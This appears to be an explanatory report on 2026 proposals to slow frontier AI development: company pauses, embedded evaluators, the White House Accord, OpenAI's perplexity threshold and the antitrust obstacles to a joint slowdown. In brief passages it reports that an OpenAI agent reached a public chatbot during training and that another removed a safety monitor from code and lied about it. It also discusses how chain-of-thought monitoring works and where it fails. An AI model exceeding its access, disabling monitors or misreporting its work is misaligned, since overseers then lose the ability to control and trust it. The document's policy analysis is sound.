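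In September an OpenAI agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure.

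Some delays that year were involuntary. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The American government can evidently hold back a model even without a law on frontier AI.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it. The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

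Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He calls that substantial. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even a company that stopped completely for six weeks would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace, and Anthropic delayed only pretraining.

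Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public in a share sale that raised 81 billion dollars. One day's trading proves little about why the shares rose, but it is some evidence against the claim that shareholders will never tolerate a delay. The rise also fits the cynical view that the whole subject is good advertising.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

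Amodei had set out his general plan on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the plan's three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model able to break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass certain safety tests before anyone developed it further. The companies might also limit computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement to countries such as China, with inspections.

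Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis supported the plan in general terms. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, training and safety practices, and would report incidents as they happened. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks.

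The arrangement has already produced useful information. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed came from a review in which METR researchers read internal data and interviewed staff. They attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Governments would need such measurements of AI's contribution to see an intelligence explosion coming, and outsiders previously had to rely on Anthropic's own figures.

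But Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because its systems also contain trade secrets. Bank supervisors have legal powers, so a bank cannot refuse them, whereas METR needs an invitation. If METR publishes something embarrassing, the company may be slower to invite it again. In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei therefore asked for a law that would require companies to accept evaluators.

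### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

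The Accord could make it normal for outsiders to inspect a company's controls, and it gives directors a duty that shareholders can ask about. But a company with weak rules can pass an audit by following them. The reported terms contain no limit on speed or capability, which is probably why Trump could sign it in the same month he rejected a slowdown.

### How would OpenAI's first threshold work?

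On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that depends on what a model can do. He would measure this by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the test.

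A perfect predictor would score 0. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures, which come from parts of its own code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The right-hand column converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
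|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Each step brought abilities that the previous models lacked, even though the steps look small. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI has not said what the first level should be. If it were 0.72, a company would track the score during training, stop before 0.72, and show that its monitoring met the standard. It could then continue to the next level, where it would have to meet another standard.

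Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit based on perplexity would not weaken as training becomes more efficient, because equally good models have the same perplexity regardless of how much computation their training used. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's argument that the measure would work no matter how much of the research AI does.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring because more capable models have been harder to monitor. Developers now mostly use another program to search a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) for signs of misconduct. This only works while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In October OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Pachocki suggests that a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could be the first milestone. Nobody has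 yet built one or defined the test it would have to pass.

Pachocki himself lists the weaknesses of perplexity. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and keep advancing. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that minimum a tiny change may bring a large gain in ability. Developers also use different test data, and a score on tidy computer code can't be compared with a score on messy web pages. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. A limit would also give companies a reason to choose a hard test, so that their models looked weaker than they were. A neutral tester could solve these testing problems by running every model on the same secret text. The tester would have to calculate the score per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

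Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into company policy on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and requiring proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that even a system that shares human aims could escape human control if nobody understood it. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, and A News reports that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

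According to the first reports, no other developer had publicly accepted the perplexity limit. Anthropic came closest. A few hours before OpenAI's post, Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to block the training or release of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. In September, OpenAI was still asking governments to set common "safety bars" for slowing or stopping development.

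Amodei also wants a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The law would require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has begun with 14, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The effect depends on how quickly models succeed each other. If a new generation takes 180 days, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI researchers cut the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. The rule would slow development much more during an explosion in AI progress than in normal times. Anthropic's 14 days would lengthen the two cycles by only 8% and 47%.

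### What may competitors agree on?

Antitrust laws forbid competitors to collude. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge some agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. They treat others, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves and accept almost no justification for them. Holland & Knight warns that judges could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output.

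The US Supreme Court has already rejected safety as a justification for limiting competition. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. European law is similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, a case that Loupia (2026) recalls in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies would have a better motive, because they would be agreeing to take more care, but like the carmakers they would also be agreeing to hold back a technology.

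The risk of cooperating depends on the subject. The table draws mainly on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* and Holland & Knight's analysis.

| What companies do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Let outside evaluators in | Very low | Each company can do it alone |
| Warn each other of attacks, flaws and incidents | Low | US agencies accepted similar sharing of cyber threats in 2014 |
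| Test models or do safety research together | Usually low | Each company still sets its own timetable |
| Write a common safety standard | Medium | It may affect product design or keep out smaller rivals |
| Exchange release dates or training budgets | High | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |
| Agree on a slower pace or a capability limit | Very high | A court may call it a limit on output |

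On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of all subscribers. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* reports that they accept each company's right to slow down by itself but object to an agreement, which they say would give customers fewer improvements for the same price. As evidence they cite the essay, the leaders' replies on the same day and the employees' July letter. Company leaders who publicly approve of an essay have not obviously made a contract. But a defendant who loses such a case has to pay three times the damage, so even a weak claim can lead lawyers to tell their clients to stop talking.

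Amodei had asked for government mediation or a waiver for some safety discussions. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet with worried companies. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the companies suggest.

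These critics are right about warnings, tests and research, which cover most of the experts' milder requests. They are less convincing about a joint slowdown, where the law really is an obstacle. The companies have several possible remedies:

- **Guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they will not prosecute, as they did for cyber threats. This would not bind states or private plaintiffs, though a court might find it persuasive.
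- **A review letter.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.
- **Registered research.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint project get the rule of reason and risk only single damages. The protection is partial and would probably not cover a slowdown.
- **A law.** Congress could exempt specified agreements, or set the speed limit itself, so that the companies would not need to agree on anything.

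It would be best for Congress to set the limit, because elected officials would then decide how much progress to give up. Although the companies cannot legally agree on a limit among themselves, Altman and Amodei can campaign together for Congress to set one, because American courts protect joint requests to the government.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. The French developer Mistral said some established companies were pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over competitors". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Loupia reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke of a cartel.

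The details of the proposals answer part of this suspicion. In June, Anthropic suggested rules that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A capability limit also restrains the leader first, while those behind can keep advancing until they reach it. But the suspicion has some basis. Companies that stop at a common limit could save billions on training and keep their existing customers, and a company that writes the safety test can write one it already passes.

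Other companies disagree. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model by itself over safety concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the competitors, opposes a slowdown too. Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but Altman and Brockman complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether others apply comparable standards. If Meta doesn't accept a limit, its rivals have a reason to abandon that limit. Both Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which suggests that the accord would do little to slow AI companies down.

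American companies cannot bind Chinese ones. Amodei responds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them. He also rejects a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

This helps his plan win support in Washington but makes Beijing less likely to accept it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei's third step needs China's consent, but his chip policy gives Chinese leaders a reason to refuse. They might reasonably ask whether the Americans would still slow down if China caught up, and Anthropic's February policy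 suggests that Anthropic would not. A promise to hold back as long as Chinese developers did the same, with evaluators on both sides, would be more persuasive, though no American company has made one.

### Which promises can an outsider check?

| Promise | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or risk report | Whether it exists and what it covers |
| Appoint an auditor and a board committee (White House Accord) | Whether the company has named them |
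| Admit embedded evaluators | What the evaluators say they could and could not see |
| Delay or pause training | Little, unless evaluators can read the training records |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for research | Nothing without access to internal records |
| Stay below a perplexity limit | Nothing until a neutral tester can run the models |

The easiest promises to check are mostly about documents and appointments. Mowshowitz finds the companies' risk reports valuable, often because they are embarrassing, but he doubts anyone could design one that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic, for instance, wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

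Checking whether a company has kept a promise that would slow development depends on people inside the company. The public learned of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic from the companies, and a competitor deciding whether to follow them had no other evidence. Embedded evaluators could provide that evidence if they had a fixed term, access to the records of every large training run, and the right to publish their findings without the company's approval. A company can grant these terms now, without an antitrust waiver or a competitor's consent.
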